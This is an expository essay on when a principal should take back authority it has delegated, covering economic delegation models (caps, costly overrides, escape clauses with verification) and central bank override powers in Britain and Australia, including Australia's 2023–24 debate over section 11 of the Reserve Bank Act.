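# When to take back delegated authority in extreme circumstances

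## Delegation, shocks and the case for taking a decision back

Delegation means letting someone else make a decision that one has the right to make. Governments leave interest rates to central banks, company headquarters leave investment to division managers, and legislatures leave detailed rules to agencies. The usual reason is that the other party knows more. Many of these arrangements also include a provision that, in unusual times, the decision can return to whoever delegated it. People disagree about when such a provision is wise, what form it should take and who should trigger it.

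In British monetary policy, for example, a committee of the Bank of England sets interest rates. According to the Bank's 1998 account of the arrangement, a Treasury observer may attend the committee's meetings and speak, but may not vote. However, section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* allows the Treasury to give the Bank directions on monetary policy if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The section does not define "extreme economic circumstances".

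When one party delegates a decision to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Here the government is the principal and the Bank is the agent. The agent has private information, meaning knowledge relevant to the decision that the principal lacks. It may also have a bias, which is a gap between the action it prefers and the one the principal would prefer with the same information. For example, a central bank that cared more about inflation than the government did would want a higher interest rate given the same data. A shock is a disturbance that changes which action is best, such as a banking panic or a sudden jump in energy prices.

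Delegation poses a problem only when the agent has both private information and a bias, as *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) explains. If the agent were unbiased, the principal could simply give it complete freedom. If the principal could observe everything the agent observes, it could write down in advance what to do in each case. When both are present, the principal has to trade control against the use of the agent's knowledge.

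### Three senses of "extreme"

"Extreme circumstances" can mean any of three things in arguments for returning authority to the principal. One is a large shock, which moves the best action far from the usual one, as when a recession calls for an interest rate several points lower. Another is high stakes, as when a small mistake in setting the rate would bring down several banks, even if the best rate is close to the usual one. The third is novelty, when past experience gives little guidance about what is likely to happen.

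A financial crisis may combine all three, which is probably why people use one word for them. But each can occur without the others, and they have quite different implications for who should decide, as a simple model shows.

### The basic model

Bengt Holmström first analysed the delegation problem formally in 1977, and later published the analysis as *On The Theory of Delegation*. In the version that Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe, a single number stands for everything relevant about the circumstances. This number is the state, s. The agent observes s and the principal does not. The decision is also a number, the action a. The principal wants the action to equal the state, and the agent wants it to be higher by a constant amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

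- principal's loss: (a − s)²
- agent's loss: (a − s − b)²

Squaring means that an error twice as large does four times the damage.

The principal cannot use payments to align the agent's decisions with its own preferences. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) also makes this assumption, which fits many public bodies well, since a finance ministry does not pay its central bank for each decision. The principal's remaining option is to commit to a set of permitted decisions and let the agent choose among them, which is how *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) frames the problem.

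If the principal permits every action, the agent picks s + b in every state. The action is then always b away from what the principal wants, and the loss is b². If the principal permits only one action, the best choice without knowing s is the average value of s. The expected loss is then the variance of s, which measures how widely the state varies around that average. So full delegation beats an uninformed decision whenever b² is smaller than the variance.

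If every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a principal who decides without knowing the state has an expected loss equal to the variance, which is 1/12, or about 0.0833. Delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1 reduces the loss to 0.01. Delegation remains better until the bias reaches about 0.29.

High stakes, one of the three senses of "extreme", therefore give the principal no reason on their own to decide in the agent's place. If the stakes rise tenfold, both losses rise tenfold and the comparison between them stays the same. Stakes start to matter when taking the decision back uses resources, such as the effort needed to find out what the agent knows, because a principal with more to lose can justify using more.

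The principal can also take a middle course and set a cap, below which the agent may choose freely. The cap has an effect only in states where the agent would like to exceed it, and in all of those states the action is the cap. The principal should therefore set the cap at the average of those states, as it would if it were choosing one action for all of them. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states this condition in general form. With a bias of 0.1 and states spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best cap is 0.9. It binds in states above 0.8, whose average is 0.9, and reduces the principal's expected loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. The best cap falls as the bias grows. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2026) notes that, for this even spread of states, delegating a single decision has no value once the bias reaches one half.

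Caps are common as spending limits, price ceilings and maximum tariffs, but they are not always the best rule. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a counterexample with two equally likely states. The agent's favourite action is 0.5 in the first state and 1 in the second, and the principal's is 0.1 lower in each. If the principal permits only 0.4 and 0.9, the agent picks 0.4 in the first state and 0.9 in the second, which is what the principal wants. No cap can achieve this. The best cap, 0.9, still lets the agent take 0.5 in the first state, and the principal's average loss is 0.005.

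How much this matters depends on the distribution of shocks. For a constant bias b, Ball and Gao guarantee a cap by requiring that the probability density of the state never fall at a proportional rate faster than 1/b. Large shocks can be rarer than small ones, as long as the density does not fall too quickly. The smaller the bias, the easier the condition is to meet. This fits the earlier finding in Alonso and Matouschek's *Relational delegation* (2007) that a cap is best under any smooth distribution if the bias is small enough.

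### Why uncertainty favours the agent

If uncertainty grows so that the state can fall anywhere between 0 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, the variance quadruples, from 0.083 to 0.333. If the agent's bias stays at 0.1, the loss from leaving the agent free to decide is still 0.01. The loss from deciding without the agent's information therefore rises from about eight times that amount to about thirty-three times.

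Dessein (2002) reached a related conclusion in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, which shows that a principal does better to hand over control than to listen to the agent and then decide, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Prendergast's *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) uses the link between uncertainty and delegation in a different kind of model, to explain employees' pay.

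This argument poses a puzzle for anyone who wants to take authority back in a crisis. In a crisis, a wide range of actions might turn out to be right, and the principal has little idea which. The argument just given implies that the principal should then give the agent more discretion, but a power like the Treasury's lets the principal reduce it.

Novelty seems at first to deepen the puzzle, because not knowing the odds strengthens the case for giving the agent freedom. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who knows the range of possible states but has no reliable view of how likely each one is, such as a headquarters whose local manager is expanding into an unfamiliar market. Since this principal cannot calculate an average loss, it chooses the rule with the least bad worst case. With states from 0 to 1 and a fixed set of permitted actions, the best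 guarantee is a loss of b² or 1/4, whichever is smaller, where b is the agent's bias. The principal should therefore give complete freedom if the bias is at most one half, and none if it is larger. A principal who knew that all states were equally likely, and had to choose between complete freedom and a fixed action, would abandon freedom at a bias of 0.29.

He and colleagues also show that the principal can improve on any fixed rule by drawing the rule at random. With a bias of one half, the best fixed rule guarantees a loss of no more than 0.25. If the principal instead imposes the single action 0.25 with probability one third, and otherwise lets the agent choose anything from 0.5 to 1, the worst expected loss falls to 0.1875, because the first rule does badly in high states and the second does badly in low ones. Few institutions would run a lottery over their own rules, but the shape of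 the best random rule is instructive. It has a default action that is always available, a forbidden band just above it, and, in some draws, a range of discretion beyond the band. The agent stays at the default in low states and finds it worthwhile to go beyond the band only in high ones. So the agent gains latitude when the case for departing from the default is strong, which is nearly the reverse of an emergency override.

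These models, however, assume that the agent sees the state perfectly. In a situation unlike any before, the agent may be guessing too. If its reading of the state contains a random error with variance v, and it acts on that reading, the principal's expected loss from leaving it in charge rises from b² to b² + v. If v is as large as the principal's own uncertainty, the agent has no informational advantage, and its bias only makes the principal worse off. Whether novelty favours the agent or the principal therefore depends on whose knowledge it reduces more.

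### When the agent's error grows with the shock

That suggests a first answer to the puzzle. The agent's error may grow with the shock, whereas the argument for delegating under uncertainty treats it as constant. Possible causes include ignorance and a bias that varies with the state. Alonso and Matouschek's general analysis includes the case of varying bias.

Suppose again that every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely and that the principal wants an action equal to the state, but the agent now wants 1.5 times the state. When the state is near 0, meaning little has happened, the two sides nearly agree. At a state of 1, the agent would choose 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the principal wants.

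Under **full discretion**, the agent chooses 1.5s, so the error is 0.5s and the loss is 0.25s². The average of s² over the range is 1/3, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 1/3 = 0.0833.

**A fixed action.** The principal sets the action at 0.5, the average state. The expected cost is the variance, 1/12, which is also 0.0833.

With **a cap at 0.75**, the agent chooses freely until s = 0.5, where its preferred action, 1.5s, reaches the cap. The loss is 0.25s² over this lower half of the range, which adds up to 0.0104. Over the upper half, the action stays at 0.75 and the loss is (0.75 − s)², which adds another 0.0104, for a total of 0.0208.

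The cap is four times as good as either alternative. It is also the best cap available, because it binds in states from 0.5 to 1, which average 0.75. In the earlier example with a constant bias of 0.1, the best cap improved on full discretion by only about 13 per cent. Limiting the agent helps far more when the disagreement is concentrated in the large cases.

| Principal's loss | State 0.25 | State 0.5 | State 0.75 | State 1 | Average |
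|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.0156 | 0.0625 | 0.1406 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |
| Fixed action of 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |
| Cap at 0.75 | 0.0156 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 |

If the range of states in the example widens from 0–1 to 0–2, as before, the loss from the fixed action quadruples. The loss from full discretion also quadruples, because the agent's overshoot grows in proportion to the state. The two losses remain equal however wide the range becomes. Greater uncertainty therefore favours delegation only to the extent that the agent's error grows more slowly than the principal's ignorance.

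An agent can also err by reacting too little. A cautious body that wants to stay near its usual policy in every state will also be furthest from the right action when the shock is largest, and a cap doesn't correct this. Melumad and Shibano studied biases that vary linearly with the state. According to Ball and Gao's account of their result, the best rule permits just two actions when the bias is sensitive enough to the state. Removing the middle options can push an agent that reacts too weakly into a bolder choice when the state is high.

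### What a cap leaves undone

In the worked example, the cap binds only in the upper half of the range, where it limits the agent without returning any authority to the principal. The principal chose 0.75 before the shock, knowing only the average of the states in which the cap would bind. When the shock arrives, nobody adjusts the action to its size, because the agent knows the size but cannot act on it and the principal never learns it.

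The drawback of this cap is that in every state above 0.75, both the agent and the principal want a higher action than it allows. Kleiner likewise observes that in high states, both parties would prefer to exceed the best cap on a single decision. The principal still cannot simply raise the cap, because the agent would then also take higher actions in middling states, where the principal does not want them.

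Kleiner shows that a principal who delegates several decisions can allow a more extreme action on one in exchange for a more moderate action on another. He also shows that with two such decisions, some discretion remains worth granting however large the agent's bias. But his leading example has two independent states, and a shock that pushes every decision upwards at once leaves the agent with little to trade.

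The other remedy, information, gives the second answer to the puzzle. Comparing the agent's bias with the variance of the state assumes that a principal who takes the decision back does not know the state. If the principal can learn it, perhaps by spending resources to check what the agent knows, it can choose the right action and avoid both losses. An escape clause, which lifts a limit in exceptional conditions, often relies on such a check.

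It is less obvious why the principal should do this only when the shock is large. If the bias is constant and the agent is unconstrained, learning the state reduces the principal's loss by b² whatever the size of the shock, so the principal should acquire the information either always or never. An argument for emergency powers therefore needs large shocks to differ in at least one of four ways. The agent's error may be greater, or a cap may be holding the action well below what both sides want. The stakes may be higher, which is where that sense of "extreme" becomes relevant. Or large shocks may be easier to observe from outside. A bank run is visible in the street, for example, whereas a quarter-point misjudgement of inflation may not show for a year.

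### Five answers and three disputes

There are five main proposals for what a principal should do. It can keep a right to override the agent but attach a penalty to using it. It can write into the rule, in advance, the conditions under which a limit on the agent lifts. It can forgo an override, on the ground that the agent's knowledge is most valuable when the shock is large. It can rely on the agent to recognise when a decision is beyond its competence and pass it up. Or it can tie the return of authority to an event or measurement that the agent does not control.

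Their supporters disagree mainly about three factual questions. The first is whether anyone, principal or agent, can recognise an extreme case while it is happening. The second is whether people who have not been making a decision can take it over in time to help. The third is whether those who hold an emergency power will use it only in emergencies and give it up afterwards.

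## Keeping a costly right to override

A cap can't help when an agent reacts too weakly to a large shock. The principal can instead keep the right to replace the agent's decision, but make that right difficult or unpleasant to use. Using it might require a vote in Parliament, start a public quarrel or bring blame for whatever follows. Small disagreements are then not worth the trouble, so the principal leaves the agent alone in ordinary times. A large shock can make stepping in worthwhile, and an agent that knows this has a reason to give way first.

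In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann turned this idea into a model of a government and its central bank. She started from earlier economists' finding that a government does badly when it sets inflation itself.

### Why a government appoints someone stricter than itself

Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, real wages fall, firms hire more people and output rises. A government that wants output above its normal level is therefore tempted to produce more inflation than people expect. But people anticipate this and raise their expectations until the government no longer gains by adding more inflation. The country ends up with high inflation and no extra output. Economists call this excess inflation the inflation bias.

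A simple version of the model quantifies this. In it, π is inflation, e is the inflation people expected, z is the output lost to a shock, and k is the amount by which the government wants output to exceed its normal level.

- output relative to normal: π − e − z
- government's loss: π² + (π − e − z − k)²
- central banker's loss: wπ² + (π − e − z − k)²

The number w measures how strongly the banker dislikes inflation relative to the government. If people's expectations are right on average, whoever sets policy chooses inflation of k/w + z/(1 + w). For the government, w is 1, so inflation averages k, and policy offsets half of each shock. For a banker with a w of 4, inflation averages k/4, but policy offsets only a fifth of each shock.

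Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, trace this trade-off to Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 work. Rogoff proposed that the government appoint a "conservative" central banker, meaning one who cares more about inflation than society does. This removes most of the inflation bias but weakens the response to shocks, which does little harm when a shock is small and a great deal when it is large.

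### How the threat works

Lohmann kept Rogoff's banker and added an override. Events happen in this order:

1. The government appoints the banker and fixes the cost of overriding the banker's decisions.
2. People form their expectations and agree wages.
3. The shock arrives.
4. The banker sets inflation.
5. The government either accepts the banker's choice or pays the cost and sets inflation itself.

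At the last step, the government overrides only if switching to its own preferred policy would bring a gain larger than the cost of overriding. The banker can predict when that will happen. After a small shock, the banker's preferred policy would not trigger an override, so the banker adopts it. After a large shock, it would, and the government would then impose its own preferred policy. The banker does better by conceding just enough to make the government indifferent between accepting and overriding. The government accepts and avoids the cost of overriding. As long as each side anticipates the other correctly, the government never overrides, but its right to do so changes policy after every large shock.

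A simplified example, without inflation expectations, shows the mechanism. Suppose the principal wants an action equal to the shock, the agent prefers 0.6 times the shock, and an override costs the principal 0.64. Left alone, the agent falls short by 0.4 times the shock. The principal's loss is the square of that shortfall, so the principal overrides when (0.4 × shock)² exceeds 0.64, which happens when the shock is larger than 2 in either direction. If shocks follow a standard normal distribution, about 4.6 per cent are that large. An agent who foresees the override moves to within 0.8 of the action the principal wants, because a miss of 0.8 causes a loss of exactly 0.64, the same as the cost of an override.

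| Size of shock | Agent's action, no override | Principal's loss | Agent's action under the threat | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.44 | 2.2 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.56 | 3.2 | 0.64 |

Shocks larger than 2 are rare, but without an override they account for about 26 per cent of the principal's expected loss. The threat of an override lowers the total expected loss from 0.16 to about 0.147. This gain is modest, but it would be larger if extreme shocks were more common than the normal distribution implies. The threat mainly caps the principal's loss from any one shock. The cap would be the same if the agent failed to foresee the override, because the principal would then override, at a loss of 0.64, and get exactly the right action. Foresight helps the agent, who keeps part of the policy it prefers.

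### Why the cost should be neither zero nor infinite

In the reduced example, the principal would do best with a free override. A cost becomes useful once inflation expectations matter. If overriding is free, the government gets its own way after every shock, people know it, and appointing a strict banker achieves nothing. Ruling out overrides entirely leaves the country with Rogoff's banker, who responds weakly to every shock.

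Suppose the government wants output 1 per cent above normal, shocks have a standard deviation of 2 and the banker's w is 4. The table compares a free override, an override that costs 2 and no override. When an override costs 2, the government tolerates inflation up to one percentage point away from what it would choose. The last column gives the loss above the ideal, in which inflation averages zero and policy still offsets half of each shock.

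| Cost of overriding | Average inflation | Inflation after a shock of 1 | Inflation after a shock of 4 | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1.65 | 0.63 |
| Infinite | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.78 |

With the intermediate cost, policy after a small shock is almost the same as the independent banker's. After a large shock, the banker makes considerable concessions. Average inflation rises only from 0.25 to 0.31 because large shocks are infrequent.

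If overriding the banker is free, adding a small cost lets the banker keep inflation slightly closer to zero than the government would. The government's choice is usually above zero, so average inflation falls. The fall in expected inflation is a real gain, while the small departure from the government's best choice does almost no harm because losses are squared. If the cost is infinite, it is better to lower it enough to make the threat of an override credible after the largest shocks. Each bit of extra accommodation raises expected inflation by the same amount, whether it follows a large shock or an equally likely small one, but it does the most good after the largest shocks, when the banker is furthest from what the government wants.

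Mihov and Sibert report Lohmann's general result that a government able to choose both the banker's preferences and the override cost does better than it would with an independent banker alone. This holds whether the independent banker shares society's preferences or is more conservative.

In the worked example, the threat of override affects about 17 per cent of shocks, nearly all of them adverse. A government that always wants higher output objects sooner to strictness in a recession than to laxity in a boom, so even a well-chosen cost doesn't make the emergency power even-handed.

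### The British power and its limits

Under section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Treasury must consult the Bank's Governor before it gives the Bank a direction, but it doesn't need the Governor's agreement. The Treasury gives the direction by order, and the order can also change the statutory rules for the committee that sets interest rates. While the order is in force, the Bank's usual statutory objectives for monetary policy, mainly price stability, have no effect.

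The order takes effect without a vote. The Treasury then lays it before Parliament, and it lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. If the Treasury acted at the start of a long recess, the order could therefore stay in force for well over a month without a vote. Every order also expires after three months, recesses included. Section 19 does not stop the Treasury from then making a new order, but that order would be subject to the same vote.

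When Mihov and Sibert wrote in 2002, New Zealand's government could override the Reserve Bank of New Zealand in an economic crisis. They cite this power, along with the similar British one, as a real attempt at Lohmann's solution.

Australia's version relies much more on publicity. Section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act applies when the government and a board of the Reserve Bank of Australia disagree about whether a policy serves the Australian people best. The two sides must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Treasurer may then recommend a policy to the Governor-General, the Crown's representative, who can impose it by order, acting on ministers' advice. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the result. Within 15 sitting days, both Houses of Parliament receive the order, the government's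 reasons and the board's statement. The Act already contained this duty to publish both sides of the argument when it was passed in 1959, according to the text on the Federal Register of Legislation.

| | United Kingdom, section 19 | Australia, section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | A difference of opinion that talks fail to resolve |
| Before the order | Treasury consults the Governor | Board states its case in writing |
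| Parliament's part | Both Houses must approve within 28 days | Both Houses receive the documents; no vote required |
| Time limit | Three months | None fixed |

The Australian design is closer to Lohmann's model. It does not define an emergency, and relies on the political consequences of intervening to keep the government out of small disputes.

### Australia's dispute over a power nobody had used

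No Australian government has ever used section 11. In 2023 an independent review of the Reserve Bank recommended repealing it, and the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, accepted the recommendation. On 29 November 2023 the government introduced a bill to repeal the section.

Two members of the review panel, Gordon de Brouwer and Renee Fry-McKibbin, defended the proposal before a Senate committee in February 2024. According to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Views on the bill* (2024), de Brouwer argued that governments had never used the power, that similar countries had nothing comparable, and that the power belonged to ministers when it should belong to Parliament. He also thought it unhealthy to set up a direct confrontation between ministers and the central bank over already hard decisions. The review had warned that a government might use the power, or threaten to, in a way that undermined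 the Bank's independence.

Some people who had run Australian monetary policy opposed repeal. Ian Macfarlane, the Bank's Governor from 1996 to 2006, argued that section 11 would be valuable once or twice a century, when the Bank and the government had a major disagreement that they could not resolve. Several people had in mind the early 1930s, when the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to expand spending. The head of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no recourse.

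Macfarlane also expected that without section 11 a government in a crisis would resort to "hastily put together legislation". Peter Costello, Treasurer from 1996 to 2007, added that a power restored this way might lack the present restrictions. Another former Governor, Bernie Fraser, called section 11 a "safety valve". Richard Denniss of The Australia Institute, a think tank, feared that ministers who lost this public procedure would pressure board members in private.

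The reviewers replied that Parliament could always legislate if a dispute were serious enough. In terms of Lohmann's model, repeal would therefore have kept the override but replaced its known cost with an unpredictable one. A government with a majority in both Houses might change the law in days, while one without a Senate majority might not be able to change it at all.

The fact that nobody had used section 11 is weaker evidence than the reviewers supposed. In Lohmann's model, an override that works perfectly goes unused. Disuse is equally consistent with a power that has no effect, so the record of orders can't show whether section 11 had any. Evidence about whether the power affected behaviour would be better, and the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report* quotes some from Macfarlane. He told the committee that senior people at the Bank had talked about section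 11 a lot and were very conscious of it. But the senators don't quote any example of an interest rate decision that the Bank changed because of it.

The reviewers also feared that the threat of an override would distort everyday decisions. Macfarlane thought it protected them, because a government with a formal but politically demanding procedure had less scope to interfere month by month. The Treasurer and the incoming Governor had made the same argument in a joint statement in 1996. De Brouwer himself agreed, when a senator asked him, that the Bank was independent even with section 11 in place.

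The committee's majority recommended passing the bill. The opposition Coalition's senators wanted to keep section 11, and so did the Greens, a smaller party whose Senate votes the government would need if the Coalition opposed the bill. Chalmers then offered the Coalition a compromise in which he would keep the power but "limit it to emergency circumstances and not just differences of opinion" (Johnston, 2024, *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms*). The talks failed, mainly over who would sit on the Bank's new interest rate board, and the government made a deal with the Greens in November 2024 instead.

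Reports of that deal are misleading about its outcome. Johnston's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* calls the surviving power an "emergency power". The Parliament of Australia's page for the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* still summarises the original proposal, which would have removed the override. Katy Gallagher, the finance minister, gave a more accurate description on the day of the vote when, according to The Nightly's *Greens and Labor seal 11-hour deal to shake up central bank structure*, she called keeping the override essentially the status quo.

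The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* confirms her account. It repeals only subsection 11(1), which required the boards to keep the government informed, and moves that duty to a new section 11A. It leaves the override in subsections 11(2) to 11(7) unchanged and adds no reference to emergencies. The condition in the *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (2025), as in force on 1 March 2025, is still a "difference of opinion". The reform did add a provision that members of the new Monetary Policy Board have complete discretion and take no direction from the government, but that provision is subject to the rest of the Act, including section 11.

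### Do comparable countries lack such a power?

The British government can override its central bank under section 19, so one of the reviewers' main arguments, that governments elsewhere lack this power, is false as a general statement. Luke Yeaman, a deputy secretary at the Australian Treasury, did not include Britain when he gave the Senate Economics Legislation Committee a list of places whose governments cannot override their central banks: Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States and the European Union.

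New Zealand is a less certain case. According to Mihov and Sibert, its government could override the central bank in a crisis in 2002, but Yeaman was speaking after the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* had replaced the earlier law. The new Act defines ministerial directions to the Bank broadly enough to include directions on government policy, but that definition alone does not establish a power over interest rates.

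The narrower claim that section 11 is looser than its British equivalent is easier to defend. The British government cannot override the Bank of England merely because it disagrees with it, and it needs Parliament's approval to continue an override for more than a few weeks. This is a reason to add a condition, a vote and a time limit to section 11, but not to repeal it. Chalmers's offer would have added the condition.

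There is also little sign that the looser power hurt Australia's reputation. Costello told the committee that he had attended meetings of the International Monetary Fund, the Bank for International Settlements and the G20, and that nobody had cited section 11 as a reason to doubt the Reserve Bank's independence. This is one former minister's recollection, though he was well placed to hear such complaints.

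### Setting the price and being believed

Mihov and Sibert doubt that any government could meet the conditions of Lohmann's result, because it would have to choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. The reduced example gives some idea of how much precision matters. With a cost of 0.64 and an agent that gives 0.6 of the shock, the threat affects 4.6 per cent of shocks. That share rises to 11 per cent if the agent gives 0.5 and falls to 0.8 per cent if it gives 0.7. With the agent still giving 0.6, a cost of 0.16 would raise the share to 32 per cent, and a cost of 1.44 would lower it to 0.3 per cent.

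This is a serious problem for finding the best possible arrangement, but it matters less for choosing between some override and none. In the reduced example, any finite cost leaves the principal better off than with no override. But once expectations matter, a cost that is too low can leave the government worse off than with no override, as the free override in the inflation example does. A government unsure of the right cost therefore has reason to err on the high side. Governments also have little control over the cost in practice. They can write a duty to publish into law, but the political damage from a quarrel with the central bank depends on how popular the bank is at the time.

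Mihov and Sibert's second objection concerns credibility. People must believe that the government would step in after an extraordinary shock if the bank did not respond, and that it would hold back in normal times. In the model, people believe both because overriding has a known cost and is worthwhile only when the disagreement is large. If people suspect that the true cost is lower, they expect more frequent overrides and more inflation, and the government loses some of the benefit of having appointed a strict banker.

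During the Australian negotiations, the Greens called on the government to use section 11 to force an immediate cut in interest rates, and the government refused. The Greens' call is some evidence for the reviewers' worry that a standing power attracts pressure to use it in ordinary times. The refusal fits Macfarlane's view that the procedure is too demanding for a government to use lightly, although ministers may have refused simply because they thought a cut was wrong.

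Mihov and Sibert's last objection is that nobody can define precisely the conditions that justify an override. People will disagree about what counts as "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government can exploit the disagreement to step in when circumstances are less than extreme. Mihov and Sibert prefer a committee of independent central bankers, which in their model responds to large shocks without any government power to intervene.

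This objection applies more to the British section 19 than to Lohmann's model. In the model, nobody has to declare an emergency, because the cost alone separates large disagreements from small ones. Section 11 works similarly. If Chalmers's compromise had become law, Australia would have had a definition to argue about. The added condition might still have been worthwhile, because it would have given critics a standard for judging the government and so made a weak case more politically damaging.

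In the delegation models described earlier, the principal hands over the decision because it cannot see the shock. Lohmann's government, however, sees the shock before deciding whether to override, and delegates only because it cannot trust itself to keep inflation low. Suppose instead that the principal in the reduced example knows how large the shock is but lacks the agent's skill in choosing a response, so its own decision would differ from the best one by an error with variance 0.8. Its expected loss from overriding is then 0.64 plus 0.8, so an override is worthwhile only for shocks larger than 3. The agent, knowing this, can stay up to 1.2 away from what the principal wants without being overridden. A government that knows much less than its central bank therefore makes a weaker threat, even with the same legal power to override.

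## Writing the exception into the rule

An override gives the decision to a principal who may know less than the agent. The principal can avoid this by writing the exception into the rule in advance and requiring the agent to prove that the exception applies. The agent then has a reason to reveal what it knows, because it can exceed the rule's limit only by providing evidence.

Halac and Yared give several examples. Division managers work within a budget but can ask headquarters for more if they document the project. Salespeople can offer discounts up to a set percentage and need a supervisor's approval to go further. Until 2010, Germany's fiscal rule allowed temporary deviations after a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". The later version names natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve each deviation, along with a plan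 for paying off the extra debt.

Setting the exception beforehand has two advantages. The principal decides what counts as sufficient proof before there is a crisis to exploit, which partly addresses Mihov and Sibert's worry about opportunistic governments. The agent also starts the process, so the principal doesn't have to watch for emergencies. But somebody has to check the agent's claim.

### A cap with an escape clause

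Halac and Yared add such a check, which they call an audit, to the basic delegation model. The rule they are most interested in works like this:

1. The principal announces a cap and, some way above it, a trigger.
2. The agent, who knows the state, either chooses an action up to the cap or asks for verification.
3. If the agent asks, the principal pays the cost of verification and learns the state exactly.
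4. If the state is above the trigger, the agent receives the action that the principal considers right for it. If the state is below the trigger, the agent receives a penalty, such as an action lower than the cap.

Agents who expect the penalty don't make unjustified requests, so the principal never has to impose it.

The earlier example of an agent that wants 1.5 times the state shows how to set the two numbers. Without verification, the best cap in that example was 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.0208. Suppose now that verification adds 0.04 to the principal's loss.

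- **Trigger.** At the trigger, the principal should be indifferent between paying for verification and leaving the action at the cap. So (trigger − cap)² = 0.04, which puts the trigger 0.2 above the cap.
- **Cap.** As before, the cap should equal the average of the states in which it binds. It now binds from cap/1.5, where the agent first reaches it, up to the trigger. So cap = ½ × (cap/1.5 + cap + 0.2).

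The solution is a cap of 0.6 and a trigger of 0.8. The agent chooses freely in states below 0.4, stays at 0.6 in states from 0.4 to 0.8, and asks for verification above 0.8. The free states and the capped states each contribute 0.0053 to the expected loss. Verification adds 0.04 in the fifth of states above the trigger, which contributes another 0.008 and brings the total to 0.0187.

The agent is willing to ask because, when the state is 0.8, it wants an action of 1.2, and a verified action of 0.8 is closer to that than the cap is.

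| State | Action, cap only | Loss | Action, cap with escape clause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.0156 | 0.375 | 0.0156 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.6 | 0.0100 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0225 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0400 |
| Average | | 0.0208 | | 0.0187 |

### Why checking the top restrains the rest

The largest improvement in the table is at a state of 0.5, which the principal never verifies. Without verification, the cap has to be high enough to be tolerable in the most extreme states, which an agent in a middling state can exploit. Once the escape clause covers extreme states, the principal can lower the cap for all other states. An agent in a middling state can't invoke the clause by pretending the state is extreme, because verification would expose the lie.

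Most of the gain in the example comes from this effect. If the principal kept the cap at 0.75 and only added verification above 0.95, the loss would fall from 0.0208 to 0.0203, a quarter of the full gain. The other three quarters depend on lowering the cap to 0.6 and moving the trigger down with it.

The cap and the trigger should both be lower when the verification cost is lower. In this example, the best cap is three times the square root of the verification cost, and the trigger is four times the square root.

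| Verification cost | Cap | Trigger | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.0022 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0073 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0187 |
| 0.0625 or more | 0.75 | none | 0.0208 |

Even at a verification cost of 0.0025, the principal leaves a fifth of the states unverified. Halac and Yared prove that verifying every state is never optimal, however low the cost, because in low states a modest limit prevents excess at less cost than an inspection. Suppose a principal verified every state and always imposed the right action. It could then also let the agent choose, without a check, the action that suits the lowest state. The agent is biased upwards, so it dislikes a low action more than the principal does. If the agent still takes this option to avoid its own share of the verification cost, the principal, which saves at least as much, must be better off too.

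### When it pays to check only middling cases

Halac and Yared prove that the cap with an escape clause is the best rule if verification is worth its cost and that cost is below a certain bound. Above that bound, the principal may do better to verify only cases in the middle.

In the first example, the agent has a constant bias of 0.1, and leaving it free gives the principal a loss of 0.01 in every state. If each check adds 0.012 to the loss, checking the highest states is worse than tolerating the bias, and no escape clause improves on the best simple cap, which is 0.9 and gives a loss of 0.0087. The loss falls to 0.0079 if the principal instead lets the agent choose any action up to 0.52, or exactly 0.9, without a check, and verifies states between 0.61 and 0.77.

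This works because it removes the options just above 0.52. An agent in a state of 0.5 would like 0.6, but the nearest unverified options are 0.52 and 0.9, so it chooses 0.52. The principal then verifies the states in the middle, for which both unverified options would be badly wrong, and saves money by not verifying the highest states.

The scheme relies on the agent's bias being moderate. When the state is 0.65, the agent wants an action of 0.75, so it prefers a verified 0.65 to an unverified 0.9 and asks for a check to get the lower action. An agent that preferred higher actions in every state would never do that. Halac and Yared show that for such an agent, the escape clause is best whenever verification is worth using at all.

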